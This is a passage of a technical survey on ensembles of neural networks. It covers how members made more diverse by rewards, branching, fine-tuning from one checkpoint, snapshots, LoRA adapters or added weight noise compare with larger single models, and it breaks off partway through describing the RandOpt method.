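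Abe and colleagues attribute this to the large networks' confidence. When four members all give the right class a probability of 99%, they can disagree more only if at least one gives it a lower probability, which makes the pooled prediction worse. Extra disagreement is useful on images that the ensemble would otherwise get wrong, but the training procedure cannot identify those test images in advance. The images on which the reward increased disagreement most were largely ones that a standard ensemble already classified correctly. Small networks are less often both confident and right, so there are more errors that disagreement can correct. Networks that predict numbers are an exception at any size, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate, and large ensembles of this kind did benefit in the study.

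Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tried a reward on their byte-level models to see whether it could restore the spread lost to late branching. The parent trained as usual after 125 bytes per weight. The branch minimised this quantity instead of its own loss:

branch's loss − 2λ × spread between branch and parent

λ sets the strength of the reward. For a pair, the spread is half the sum of the two losses minus the pooled loss. With λ = 1, the branch's own loss therefore cancels out, leaving twice the pooled loss minus the parent's loss. Since the branch can't change the parent, it is training directly to make the pair's pooled prediction as good as possible.

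With λ = 1, the spread rose to 2.3 to 2.7 times its previous value at the four sizes tested, but the average member loss rose by almost as many bits per byte. In the smallest model, the spread grew by 0.0129 bits per byte and the average member loss by 0.0122, so the pooled loss fell by only 0.0007. At one of the other sizes, the pooled loss rose. When the researchers averaged the probabilities directly instead of pooling them geometrically, the reward made the pair worse at all four sizes.

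In the smallest model, the ordinary late branch had 25% of the spread of independent runs. The reward raised this to 67%, but nearly all of the added spread came from making the branch's predictions worse. Independent runs had a pooled loss 0.023 bits per byte lower than the ordinary branch, and even the best reward strength closed only 4% of that gap.

It isn't clear that confidence also explains this failure. These models had at most 51 million weights, and the next byte is often uncertain, so they should have made errors that disagreement could correct. Each size had only one pair, and the net changes are small enough that ordinary variation between runs could matter. The reward brought no consistent benefit, though it did little harm to the pooled predictions.

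A study of diffusion models gives some further support. These models generate an image by starting from random noise and removing a little at each step, and an ensemble can average its members' estimates at every step. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) made the members more varied in three ways, none of which added a disagreement term to the loss. They measured image quality by FID, a statistical distance between generated and real images, where lower is better. Their ordinary single models averaged 4.79 on a standard set of small photographs.

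Larger random starting weights in the final layer made five members somewhat more varied, but the members' average FID worsened to 5.07 and the ensemble's was 5.21. Withholding two of the ten kinds of object from each member had a much stronger effect. The members then averaged 9.65, and combining them improved this to 7.13, still far worse than one ordinary model. Members trained for less time were also weaker and had more varied errors. Averaging helped them more, but the benefit shrank as training continued, and eventually averaging made the results worse.

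Here too, increasing variety did not help when it made the individual members worse. The comparison with the classifiers is loose, however, because diffusion ensembles did poorly even when nothing was done to increase variety. An ensemble of five ordinary models had an FID of 4.98, slightly worse than the average single model, although averaging did lower the loss the models are trained to minimize. Part of the problem is evidently that a lower loss doesn't always mean better images.

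### Several models or one larger model

The computing power used for an ensemble could instead train one larger model. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues compared how fast the benefits of these two options shrink as models grow. Spread falls in proportion to N^(−γ), where N is the number of weights and γ is between about 0.08 and 0.20, depending on the model family. The avoidable loss falls faster, with exponents between about 0.16 and 0.31.

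Spread falls slowly as models grow, mainly because of difficult tokens. The models' predictions soon match where the next token is nearly certain, but they continue to differ on difficult tokens. For the byte-level models, training text beyond the first 25 bytes per weight changed the spread little.

Consider a pair of models with N weights each. For the same computing power, a developer could train one model with 2N weights on the same text. The pair is better if its spread exceeds the improvement from doubling the size. Write the part of the loss that depends on size as aN^(−α) and the spread of a very large ensemble as cN^(−γ). Doubling the size lowers the loss by a(1 − 2^(−α))N^(−α), and the pair's spread is (c/2)N^(−γ). If α is larger than γ, the benefit of doubling shrinks faster, and the pair wins once N exceeds

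N* = [a(1 − 2^(−α)) / (c/2)]^(1/(α − γ))

The formula guarantees a crossover if both laws continue to hold, but it is very sensitive to errors. If α and γ differ by 0.1, which is typical of these families, the outer exponent is ten, and a 10% error inside the brackets changes N* by a factor of 2.6. The unavoidable loss is uncertain and affects both a and α, so the estimated crossover for Pythia, an older open family, ranges from 3 trillion to 1,600 trillion weights per member.

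A developer who trains one model instead of two can also spend part of the budget on more text. Under the paper's assumptions, the most efficient single model has about 1.4 times as many weights as each member of the pair and trains on about 1.4 times as much text, which makes it harder for the pair to beat. For DataDecide, another open family, the estimated crossover at equal training compute is still much lower, between 20 billion and 750 billion weights per member. DataDecide models train on more text than is efficient for their size, so this range may not apply to other recipes. The range also covers only the uncertainty about the unavoidable loss, and it assumes that trends in models of about a billion weights or less continue at far larger sizes.

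Most of the measured ensembles still had a higher loss than the larger model, although the gap generally narrowed with size. One DataDecide pair, whose members had 371 million weights each, had a pooled loss of 0.5594, against 0.5650 for a 759-million-weight model trained on the same amount of text. But a 598-million-weight model trained on about a quarter more text, with nearly the same training compute as the pair, had almost exactly the same loss as the pair. All of these models were checkpoints at different stages of their planned runs, so this is weak evidence either way.

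Ensembles did better on specialised text, such as chess games, folk tunes in musical notation, molecular formulas and computer-checked proofs. The spread was often several times as large as on web text, and many ensembles beat single models with the same budget. This suggests that ensembles may help with unusual inputs, though the models may well have seen similar material in training.

Abe and colleagues found that the quality of the members mattered more than their diversity in ensembles of image classifiers. They formed more than a thousand ensembles from networks of many designs. Mixing designs helped slightly among networks of similar quality, but the best ensembles consisted of the most capable networks, which also agreed with each other the most.

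Branching does not make it easier for a pair to outperform a larger model. A pair that shares half its training takes the compute of 1.5 training runs, so a single model trained on the same text with the same compute has 1.5 times the weights of one member. If α is 0.25, that model gets 61% of the improvement from doubling the weights, while the branched pair keeps 37% of the spread of an independent pair. The branched pair would have to be larger than an independent pair to outperform the single model.

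## Image classifiers fine-tuned several times from one checkpoint

People who build an ensemble for their own task usually have only one pretrained checkpoint, because developers rarely release more than one pretraining run of a large model. They can fine-tune it five times, but the resulting variants will agree with each other more than variants of five separately pretrained models, as the T5 reward models did. The usual explanation is that the variants all stay in the basin where pretraining ended, just as the late branches of the byte-level models are also thought to share one basin. The main evidence comes from image classifiers trained between 2017 and 2023, all small by today's standards. Since 2025, researchers have repeated parts of the tests on language models.

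### A straight line between two networks

Two networks of the same design have the same list of weights with different values, so we can blend them by multiplying the weights of one by 1 − λ and those of the other by λ, then adding them up. We move λ from 0 to 1 in small steps, which traces a straight line between the two networks, and measure the loss of the blended network at each step. If the loss stays about as low as at the ends, the two networks are in the same basin. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them. We use a straight line because curved low-loss paths connect almost any two trained networks.

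Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020), in *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, ran this test on ResNet-50, a common image classifier, pretrained on ImageNet photographs. They fine-tuned it on other photographs, clip art, sketches and chest X-rays. They found no barrier between two fine-tuned copies, and some blends were slightly more accurate than either copy. Networks trained on the new task from random weights had clear barriers between them, even when both started from the same random weights. On photographs, two fine-tuned networks were 193 units apart, while two trained from scratch were 815 apart. On chest X-rays, the distances were much more similar, at 200 and 255.

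The fine-tuned networks also made very similar mistakes, and each pair had fewer images that only one network misclassified. The second result is partly due to accuracy, because more accurate networks make fewer mistakes overall.

Two networks can behave the same even if their weights are far apart or a barrier separates them. Reordering the units in a layer, together with their connections, doesn't change any output. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, shuffled units in one block of a language model from the Qwen2.5 family. The block's outputs stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between the shuffled weights and those of a fine-tuned version fell from 1.000 to 0.002. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists of weights are proportional and near 0 when they are unrelated.) According to *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026), reordering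 the units of separately trained networks to match can nearly remove the barrier between them. Finding out whether variants make different mistakes therefore requires comparing their predictions.

### Five checkpoints against one

*To Stay or Not to Stay in the Pre-train Basin* (Sadrtdinov, Pozdeev and colleagues, 2023) makes this comparison with ResNet-50 image classifiers. As in the reward-model study, the five members of a fine-tune ensemble all started from one checkpoint, while each member of a pretrain ensemble started from a different one. The checkpoints came from ten separate pretraining runs on ImageNet photographs, five with labels and five without. For each task, the researchers replaced the last layer with a new random one and fine-tuned all the weights. The tasks included CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which consist of small photographs in 10 and 100 classes, and SUN-397, which consists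 of pictures of places in 397 classes.

The pretrain ensembles, whose members come from different checkpoints, were more accurate in all six comparisons, by 0.17 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by up to 2.42 on SUN-397. Their members were individually no better, so the gap comes from the members differing more from each other. The researchers measured this difference as the share of test images on which two members give different answers, divided by the error rate of the worse member. On CIFAR-100, after pretraining without labels, each network was wrong on about 14% of the images. Two networks from one checkpoint disagreed on about 9.3% of them, and two from different checkpoints on about 11.3%.

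We can calculate a minimum for shared failures from these figures. If two such networks never failed on the same image, they would disagree on 28% of the images, which are all those that either got wrong. Each shared failure reduces the number of disagreements by two if both networks give the same wrong answer, and by one if they give different ones. Two networks from one checkpoint must therefore fail together on at least 9.4% of the images, compared with 2% if their errors were independent. For networks from different checkpoints, the minimum is 8.4%, so even with separate pretraining, two networks share at least 60% of their errors.

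### Snapshots along one run

The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the weights. Snapshot ensembling raises and lowers it repeatedly to get several members out of one run. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, divided training into cycles with these steps:

1. Start with a high learning rate, α₀.
2. Lower it to almost zero along half a cosine wave. After s of the C steps in a cycle, the rate is (α₀/2) × [1 + cos(πs/C)]. The network settles at a low point of the loss.
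3. Save a checkpoint, called a snapshot.
4. Raise the rate back to α₀ at once, which pushes the network out of the low point, and begin the next cycle.

The ensemble averages the snapshots' predictions. On CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues trained a 100-layer network from random weights in six cycles of 50 passes through the data. The ensemble's error rate was 17.41%, against 19.25% for a single network with the same total training. An ensemble of copies saved at equal intervals from an ordinary run did no better than the single network (19.30%). An ensemble of six networks, each trained from new random weights for 50 passes, had an error rate of 18.38%. These networks presumably differed more, but each had learned less, so sharing training worked better with this budget.

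Sadrtdinov and colleagues fine-tuned the first ensemble member in the ordinary way, then started each further training cycle where the last one ended. On CIFAR-100, test accuracy fell with every cycle, although accuracy on the training images rose or was already at its maximum. The network was moving further from the pretrained checkpoint with each cycle and overfitting the fine-tuning data.

Their variant, StarSSE, starts every later member from the first fine-tuned network, so the later members can train in parallel. Although the members share the first fine-tuning run as well as the pretraining, they can end up further apart than the members of a fine-tune ensemble. The first run has already found good weights for the task, so the others can explore around them with a learning rate that would be too high for ordinary fine-tuning. On CIFAR-100 with label-free pretraining, the best setting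 was four times the usual rate for half the usual number of passes. With this setting, training five members takes as much compute as three ordinary fine-tuning runs.

| Pretraining and task | Fine-tune ensemble | Snapshots | StarSSE | Pretrain ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With labels, CIFAR-10 | 97.52% | 97.30% | 97.39% | 97.69% |
| With labels, CIFAR-100 | 85.65% | 86.04% | 86.30% | 86.82% |
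| With labels, SUN-397 | 62.23% | 63.63% | 64.20% | 64.65% |
| Without labels, CIFAR-10 | 97.97% | 97.94% | 98.06% | 98.14% |
| Without labels, CIFAR-100 | 87.33% | 87.11% | 87.63% | 88.10% |
| Without labels, SUN-397 | 65.77% | 65.79% | 66.37% | 67.04% |

StarSSE beat the fine-tune ensemble in five of the six rows, closing 39% to 81% of the gap to the pretrain ensemble. With CLIP, a model pretrained on captioned images, StarSSE also beat repeated fine-tuning, but it had no clear advantage on clip art.

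The largest gain, on SUN-397 after pretraining with labels, may be partly due to a weak baseline. The researchers chose the ordinary learning rate to make single networks accurate, and it was the lowest they tried, which probably kept the ensemble members close together. The best learning rate for StarSSE was 32 times as high.

A simpler remedy is to vary the training settings and the random alterations of the training images between fine-tuning runs. On SUN-397 with label-free pretraining, this raised the fine-tune ensemble's accuracy to 66.51%, slightly above plain StarSSE. The order of the methods stayed the same, however, because StarSSE rose to 66.69% with varied image alterations and the pretrain ensemble reached 67.49% with both changes.

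### Staying in the basin or leaving it

Higher learning rates and longer cycles move members further from their starting point. The next table shows the effect on CIFAR-100 after pretraining without labels. Both settings are given as multiples of their values in ordinary fine-tuning, and the disagreement score is the measure described above, multiplied by 100.

| Ensemble of five | Learning rate, passes | Average member | Disagreement score | Ensemble |
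|---|---|---|---|---|
| StarSSE, cautious | ×0.25, ×1 | 85.95% | 39 | 86.41% |
| StarSSE, best | ×4, ×0.5 | 85.79% | 72 | 87.63% |
| StarSSE, far-ranging | ×4, ×4 | 83.65% | 82 | 86.20% |
| Snapshots, cautious | ×0.25, ×1 | 85.87% | 47 | 86.57% |
| Snapshots, best | ×2, ×0.5 | 85.27% | 72 | 87.11% |
| Snapshots, far-ranging | ×4, ×4 | 82.52% | 81 | 85.60% |
| Fine-tune ensemble | ×1, ×1 | 85.96% | 66 | 87.33% |
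| Pretrain ensemble | ×1, ×1 | 85.96% | 80 | 88.10% |

Moving from the cautious StarSSE setting to the best one nearly doubled the disagreement between members and made them only slightly worse. There was still no barrier in the straight-line test, so the extra diversity came from inside the basin. In the far-ranging setting, snapshot members left the basin and StarSSE members ended up roughly at its edge. With StarSSE, averaging then added 2.55 points to the average member instead of 1.84, but the members had lost 2.14 points, so the ensemble got worse.

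Members of the pretrain ensemble disagree about as much as members of the far-ranging ones, but without losing accuracy. Good networks therefore exist in other basins, but more training on the new task did not find them. Sadrtdinov and colleagues suspect this is because the training cycles use only the loss on the new task, so nothing preserves what the network learned in pretraining. When they penalized moving away from the first fine-tuned network, the far-ranging snapshot ensemble's accuracy rose from 85.60% to 87.26%, which recovered the lost accuracy but did not beat StarSSE. They leave open whether some other method could move out of the basin without losing the benefit of pretraining.

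On chest X-rays, however, pretrain ensembles were hardly better than fine-tune ensembles, and StarSSE beat both. A plausible reason is that X-rays look so unlike the pretraining photographs that a model loses little by moving away from the checkpoint.

Ensemble members that differ more on familiar images don't necessarily help on unfamiliar ones. The researchers also tested the CIFAR-100 networks on images damaged by noise, compression and other corruptions. The StarSSE ensemble did worse than the fine-tune ensemble on these images, although it had done better on clean ones. The best StarSSE members still disagreed more than the fine-tune members, with scores of 67 and 63, but their average accuracy was lower, at 57.9% against 58.5%.

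### Several pretrained models and few labelled images

A developer with access to several pretrained models can get diversity from the differences between them as well as from fine-tuning. Mustafa, Riquelme and colleagues built ensembles for 19 image tasks, with only 1,000 labelled images per task, in *Deep Ensembles for Low-Data Transfer Learning* (2020). They had 15 ResNet-50 networks pretrained with different seeds on a very large Google image collection, and 244 "experts", each pretrained on one branch of the collection's categories.

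Fine-tuning all of these networks for every task would have taken too much compute, so the researchers first tested how well each one could classify a training image from the labels of the images whose representations in that network were most similar. They fine-tuned the best 15 with four learning-rate schedules each, then built the ensemble greedily, adding at each step the network that most reduced the loss on held-out images.

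A single fine-tuned network averaged 70.6% accuracy, and the best ensemble made by fine-tuning one checkpoint up to 60 times with varied settings averaged 75.6%. Using the 15 differently seeded checkpoints raised the average to 76.5%, and adding the experts raised it to 76.8%. Fine-tuning one checkpoint therefore achieved about four fifths of the total gain, though some of that gain may come from picking good networks among 60 candidates. The experts helped mainly on natural photographs, which resembled their pretraining data.

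In a separate test on altered versions of ImageNet, ensembles with diversity from pretraining were on average 2.2 points more accurate than those with diversity from fine-tuning alone. This is better than StarSSE's result on unfamiliar images, but it requires many pretraining runs. Mustafa and colleagues point out that the same pretrained networks can be reused for every later task, which spreads the computation across tasks.

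### Averaging the weights

Running five networks on every input takes five times as much compute as running one. If the networks are in one basin, we can instead average their weights into a single network, called a model soup. Suppose each network has a single weight w and its loss is (w − 3)². Networks at w = 2 and w = 4 both have a loss of 1, and their average, at w = 3, has a loss of 0. Averaging fails when a barrier of higher loss separates the networks. If the loss is (w² − 1)², networks at w = −1 and w = 1 both have a loss of 0, but their average, at w = 0, has a loss of 1.

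When the members' weights are close together, a soup of them makes nearly the same predictions as their ensemble, because small changes in the weights change the outputs almost proportionally. The members' deviations from the average weights add up to zero, so their effects on the outputs nearly cancel.

A good soup needs more than members that lie in one basin. On CIFAR-100, Sadrtdinov and colleagues found that averaging the weights of ordinary fine-tuned networks gave no improvement over a single network, although no significant barrier separated them. The best StarSSE members lay in a more bowl-shaped part of the basin. After label-free pretraining, their soup matched their ensemble on clean images and clearly beat both that ensemble and the ensemble of ordinary fine-tuned networks on corrupted images. Soups of members that ranged far failed because barriers separated the members.

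But a soup gives only one answer, so correct members can no longer outvote a wrong one, and their disagreement can't be used to identify doubtful inputs. A soup can be more accurate than any of its members, but the members have to be kept separate if they are to be used to detect one another's mistakes.

### Tests on current models

Newer measurements support the idea that networks fine-tuned from one checkpoint share a basin. *A Model Zoo of Vision Transformers* (2025) found that fine-tuned vision transformers, a more recent type of image classifier, were about ten times closer to their pretrained parent than pretrained networks were to each other. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that pretraining puts language models in a basin that widens with model size. A wide basin contains many usable networks, and *Ex Uno Pluria*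 (Nam and Lee, 2024) created ensemble members without further training by randomly rounding one model's weights up or down.

Wang compared published base models with their instruction-tuned versions. In all eight pairs, the cosine similarity between the two versions' weights, measured within blocks, averaged above 0.99. For four Qwen2.5, Mistral and Llama models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, the loss on Wikipedia text fell steadily along the line from the tuned version's weights to the base model's, with no barrier.

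Versions of Qwen2.5 that had continued pretraining on code or mathematics were much further away, with similarities of 0.53 to 0.75. For two of them, the loss rose by about 7 to 8 nats towards the base model's end of the line, even though the base model itself predicts such text well. The test apparently blended only the blocks and kept the specialised version's input and output layers, so the model at that end combined the base model's blocks with layers that didn't match them. The similarities are therefore better evidence than the losses that long further training can move a model out of the basin.

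Wang compared each variant only with its base model and did not build ensembles. Nobody appears to have used current language models to repeat the comparison between StarSSE and separate pretraining.

Snapshots are being used again in pretraining, though. *q0* (2026) describes collecting them from a few parallel runs with cyclic learning rates. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) reports that when a model trained on the same limited text many times, cycling the learning rate consistently gave a lower loss on held-out text than holding it at its peak. Large steps are less risky in these runs than in fine-tuning, because the model is still training on the pretraining text and can relearn what it loses.

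## Small adapters on one frozen model

A fine-tuned ensemble needs a complete set of weights for every member. Five copies of a model with eight billion weights means storing 40 billion weights and loading each copy before using it. With adapters, all members share one copy of the pretrained weights, and each adds only its own adapter, often about 1% of the model's size.

Members that share 99% of their weights seem likely to make the same mistakes. The adapters that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues trained on partly trained language models were indeed very alike, but several other studies report good results with adapter ensembles. Differences in what each study compared its ensemble with explain much of this conflict.

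### One matrix, many members

A layer of a neural network multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of weights W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves W unchanged and trains two much smaller matrices, A and B, alongside it. Member i of the ensemble then uses the matrix

W + BᵢAᵢ

If W is a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, it contains 16,777,216 numbers. At rank 16, Aᵢ is 16 × 4,096 and Bᵢ is 4,096 × 16, so together they contain 131,072 numbers, about 0.8% of W. Five members therefore need 1.04 times the storage of W, instead of five times for five full copies.

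The product BᵢAᵢ is the same size as W but much more limited, because Aᵢ reduces the 4,096 input numbers to 16 and Bᵢ computes the outputs from those 16. Anything in the input that the 16 numbers leave out can't affect the adapter's output.

Training usually starts with random numbers in A and zeros in B. Their product is then zero, so every member begins as a copy of the base model. Only B changes at the first step, because the gradient for A has B as a factor and B is still zero. Each member's A condenses the input differently, so the members' weights move in different directions even if they see the same examples in the same order. Their outputs may still change in much the same way, since they are all trained on the same data with the same loss.

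BatchEnsemble (Wen, Tran and Ba, 2020), an older method, gives each member one scaling factor for every row of the shared matrix and one for every column. The member multiplies each weight by its row and column factors, whereas LoRA adds an update to the weights. For the same matrix, each member needs 8,192 numbers, about 0.05% of W. The members can differ even less than with LoRA. For example, a weight of zero in the shared matrix stays zero in every member.

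### Adapters from one training run

*LoRA Ensembles for Large Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, 2023) brought the idea to large language models and reported better accuracy and uncertainty estimates than with a single adapter. *LoRA-Ensemble* (Mühlematter and colleagues, first released in 2024) reported that its ensemble had diverse members and well-calibrated predictions. (A well-calibrated model is right, for example, 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%.) However, *ST-LoRA* (Farag, Hoxha and colleagues, 2026) notes that this ensemble took as long to train as one made of full networks.

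Farag and colleagues instead used snapshot ensembling, which takes all members from one training run, but they saved only the adapter rather than the whole network at the end of each learning-rate cycle. Their networks label every pixel in photographs of cauliflower and sweet pepper plants. For one of these networks, Mask2Former, a saved adapter took up 5.5 megabytes, compared with 431.8 megabytes for a full copy. On a Raspberry Pi, a small computer, loading a member took 8 milliseconds instead of about a second.

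Once loaded, the ensemble with adapters was no faster to run than one made of full copies, because the image still has to pass through the whole network once per member. Processing an image took 1,170 billion multiplications and additions with adapters, 1,148 billion with full copies and 230 billion with a single network. Training the adapters used between 6% less and 11% more energy than training full copies, depending on the network.

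Over five seeds, the adapter ensemble predicted about as well as an ensemble of full snapshots. The usual score, the overlap between predicted and true regions, was slightly higher with adapters for one network (67.8% against 67.2%), slightly lower for another (67.5% against 68.7%) and not significantly different for the third. Calibration error was 31% lower with adapters for the first network and about the same for the other two.

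Full snapshots are a weak baseline here, because on the cauliflower images both kinds of ensemble had three to five points less overlap than a single network. Farag and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which can override a confident correct prediction. But averaging alone would rarely reduce overlap this much if the members were as good as the single network, so the snapshots themselves were probably weaker.

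They also suspected that the members were too alike, because only the learning-rate schedule made them differ. So they trained members with different random rotations and flips of the images and tested them on corrupted cauliflower photographs. This improved both overlap and calibration for the adapter ensemble. For full snapshots, it improved calibration but reduced overlap. More diverse members may explain part of the gain, but training on rotated and flipped images can also make a single network more robust.

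### What makes adapters differ

Language models trained by reinforcement learning tend to settle too early on one kind of response. *POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) uses an ensemble to keep them exploring. A randomly chosen member writes each response, so the ensemble tries several kinds of response as long as its members disagree about what will earn a high reward.

In this method, the adapters sit only on the last matrix, which turns the model's internal representation into a score for every possible next token. The members share all earlier layers, which also continue to train rather than staying frozen. For Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion weights, going from one member to 16 made a training round 7.7% longer and raised peak memory use by 16.8%. The drawback is that all members use the same representation, like reward models that differ only in their heads.

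To measure diversity, Menet and colleagues used the normalised Jensen–Shannon divergence. It compares each of the n members with the average of all members:

diversity = (average KL divergence of a member from the average) / ln n

The KL divergence between two sets of probabilities is 0 if they are the same and grows as they differ more. The diversity score is 0 if all members are identical and 1 if no two of them ever give the same response. For two members choosing between the same two responses, the score is about 0.15 if one member's probabilities are 90% and 10% and the other's are 50% each.

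Raising the rank from 16 to 256 consistently increased this score, and the models learned best at ranks 128 and 256. At rank 128, each member of the Qwen3-8B ensemble needs about 20 million weights, mostly because the last matrix has a row for each of roughly 150,000 tokens. The adapters also needed a learning rate 10 to 100 times as high as the shared layers did.

Diversity also depended on giving each member a different random weighting of the data. Each member weights each response by a whole number drawn from a Poisson distribution with a mean of one, so in training it skips about 37% of the responses, counts another 37% once and counts the rest at least twice. When Menet and colleagues gradually moved all the weights towards one, diversity fell. With equal weights, only the random starting values of A distinguish the members.

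In the byte-level models of Ravanbakhsh and colleagues, a higher rank did not reliably increase the spread. This seems to contradict the effect of rank in POETS, but the training and the measure were different. The byte-level adapters continued ordinary pretraining, without a separate weighting of the data for each member. The POETS score applies to whole responses, where small differences between tokens add up.

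Suppose the KL divergence between two members is 0.01 per token, too little to notice in any one token. Over 1,000 tokens it adds up to 10, while telling 16 equally likely members apart takes only about 2.8, the natural logarithm of 16. One could then nearly always tell which member wrote a response, so the score would be close to 1. In the best runs, the score came close to 1 within the first 5% of training. Two members with such a score may still make the same mistake in a maths problem and just word it differently.

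A test on the design of drug-like molecules gives better evidence that the disagreement is useful. Training makes responses with high rewards more likely, so the change in a response's probability implies an estimate of its reward. The variance of the members' estimates had a correlation of 0.47 to 0.50 with the squared error of their average, against a maximum of 0.58 for perfectly calibrated members whose errors follow a bell curve. The members tended to disagree more where they were more wrong. However, correlation doesn't depend on scale, so it would be the same if shared mistakes made every squared error ten times as large, even though the members would then greatly underestimate their errors.

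The ensemble also overfitted less than a single model with the same kind of extra adapter. On programming problems, the single model learned to pass the public tests used for training but didn't improve as much on hidden tests, while the ensemble's gains carried over to the hidden tests. Menet and colleagues acknowledge that sharing so many weights may make the uncertainty estimates worse than those of a standard ensemble.

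### Streams trained to be less alike

*Neural Diversity Regularizes Hallucinations in Language Models* (Chakrabarti and Balachundhar, 2025) adds a loss term intended to make adapters differ. Its method, ND-LoRA, sends the same text through a frozen model several times in parallel. Each pass, called a stream, has its own adapters and 48 trainable prefix tokens. A small network then computes a weighted average of the streams' final representations, and the model makes a single prediction from it. The streams make no separate predictions that could be put to a vote, so a correct minority can help only by shifting this average.

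They measured how alike the streams are by an index D, based on the cosine similarity of their representations. It is 1 for identical streams and 0 for unrelated ones. From D they derived a limit on the probability of a hallucination, which they define as an error larger than some tolerance:

probability ≤ v / (v + s), where v = (1 − cD)/P + cD

P is the number of streams, and s is the square of the tolerance divided by the variance of a single stream's error. The expression for v is the formula for the variance of an average, with cD in place of the correlation. The limit follows from Chebyshev's inequality, which bounds how often a quantity with a given variance can be far from its mean. With s = 4, the limit is 20% for a single stream, 5.9% for four streams with uncorrelated errors, and 13.5% for four streams whose errors have a correlation of 0.5.

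The step from D to the correlation of errors is the weak point. The constant c is at least the square of the readout's condition number, the ratio between the most and the least it stretches any direction. If that ratio is 10, c is at least 100. Even a D of 0.15 then limits the correlation only to 15, which rules nothing out because correlations can't exceed 1. Chakrabarti and Balachundhar fitted c and s to the benchmark results instead of calculating c from the model. The fitted curve explained 94% of the variation, which supports the shape of the curve but doesn't confirm the limit.

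The index also does not separate errors from correct content. In their model, each stream contains the same correct representation plus its own error. Streams with small errors would therefore look alike and have a high D, even though small errors are the best possible case.

The added term in the loss comes from Barlow Twins, a method for training image networks. For two streams, it works like this:

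1. Rescale each of the 896 numbers in a representation, called features, to a mean of zero and a variance of one.
2. Calculate the correlation of every feature in one stream with every feature in the other, which gives an 896 by 896 matrix.
3. Penalise the distance between this matrix and the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

The zeros mean that different features should be uncorrelated, and the ones mean that the same feature should take the same value in both streams. Two identical streams would therefore have no penalty if their features were uncorrelated with one another. The term can push streams apart only because features usually are correlated. Completely unrelated streams have a penalty of about 30 (the square root of 896), and identical streams have a larger one if the typical correlation between different features exceeds about 0.03. This may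 explain why the streams became less alike in practice.

### Decorrelation or extra capacity

All the experiments used one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B. On six hallucination tests, the average score was 14.6% higher than with a single adapter. For that figure, Chakrabarti and Balachundhar picked the best number of streams for each test from the same results. With four streams on every test, the gain was 12.8%.

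These are relative changes in the score, not reductions in errors. The largest gain, 25.6% on judging summaries, took the score from 40.0% to 50.2%, so errors fell by 17%. Three of the six tests come from HaluEval, which tests whether a model can detect hallucinations in a text. If the two answers are equally common, guessing gives about 50%, and the best scores on these tests were between 45% and 52%. Much of the improvement could have come from the model no longer being strongly biased toward one answer. On TriviaQA, which tests factual knowledge, four streams lowered the score from 19.1% to 17.2%.

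Extra trainable weights do not explain the gains, because the single adapter had a higher rank to make up for its missing companions. Extra computation is also an unlikely explanation. Four streams take about four times the computation of one, but they barely helped when they shared an adapter. The following results are for four streams, compared with one:

| Streams | Similarity index D | Average change in score |
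|---|---|---|
| Shared adapter | 0.999 | +0.5% |
| Shared adapter, added loss term | 0.999 | +1.4% |
| Separate adapters | 0.354 | +2.9% |
| Separate adapters, added loss term | 0.153 | +4.9% |
| Separate adapters in attention layers only, added loss term | 0.411 | +12.8% |

The added term improved results by two points with separate adapters in all layers, and by almost one point with a shared adapter. The streams stayed practically identical with the shared adapter, so that gain can't come from making them less alike. Restricting the adapters to the attention layers, which combine information from different tokens, gave by far the largest improvement and made the streams more alike. The table doesn't include attention-only adapters without the added term, so we can't tell how much decorrelation contributed to the best result.

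Chakrabarti and Balachundhar ran two further tests of this question. When they made the added term stronger, the score on one HaluEval test rose from 32.0% to 39.8%, but another HaluEval test showed no clear trend and the model became worse at predicting ordinary text. They also copied parts of one stream into another to make the streams more alike. Scores fell by only 0.3 to 0.7 percentage points, less than the reported standard errors, although the paper gives very small p-values for these drops. Copying parts between streams can also damage the model in other ways. The experiments show that separate adapters in the right layers can help, but they provide only weak evidence that decorrelation is the cause.

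### What the adapters were compared with

| Study | Compared with | Result for adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Farag and colleagues | Full snapshots from one run | About equally good |
| Menet and colleagues | A single policy | More exploration, less overfitting |
| Chakrabarti and Balachundhar | A single adapter with as many weights | Better on hallucination tests |
| Ravanbakhsh and colleagues | Fully trainable branches and independent runs | Much less spread |

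These results are compatible. An ensemble needs only a little diversity to improve on a single model, and full snapshots from one run also share their pretraining and most of their fine-tuning. The two- to fourfold loss of spread was measured against branches that could change all their weights, and separate pretraining runs differed even more. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues expect the same limitation in the language-model ensembles of Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph, and in methods that take members from the last part of one run.

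The tasks also differed, and adapters may diverge more on a new task than during the last part of pretraining. No study in the table tested this by fine-tuning adapters on the same data for both a single base model and several separately pretrained ones.

Better calibration doesn't show whether members share failures either. Suppose three members choose the same wrong answer with probabilities of 99%, 80% and 70%. Their average is 83%, so the ensemble is less overconfident than the first member but still gives the wrong answer. ND-LoRA doesn't address this directly, because its added term acts on internal representations. Some other methods instead train several heads to give different answers on unfamiliar inputs.

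## Random noise added to pretrained weights

Adapters still need training. It takes even less work to make a variant by adding random numbers to the base model's weights and stopping there. Nobody has to store such a copy, because anyone with the base model can recreate it from the seed and the scale of the noise. (Other methods correct the weights afterwards so that the copies still agree on known data.)

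In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) found that many copies of a large language model with random noise added to their pretrained weights are at least as good as the original on a given task, and that a vote among the best copies can compete with ordinary further training. They attribute this to a dense thicket of specialists around the pretrained weights. In October 2026, a second group got similar gains without changing any weights, which makes it doubtful that the noisy copies are specialists.

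### Guess, check and vote

Gan and Isola call their method RandOpt. If θ stands for the base model's weights, it works like this:

1. For every weight, draw a random number from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Call the whole list ε.
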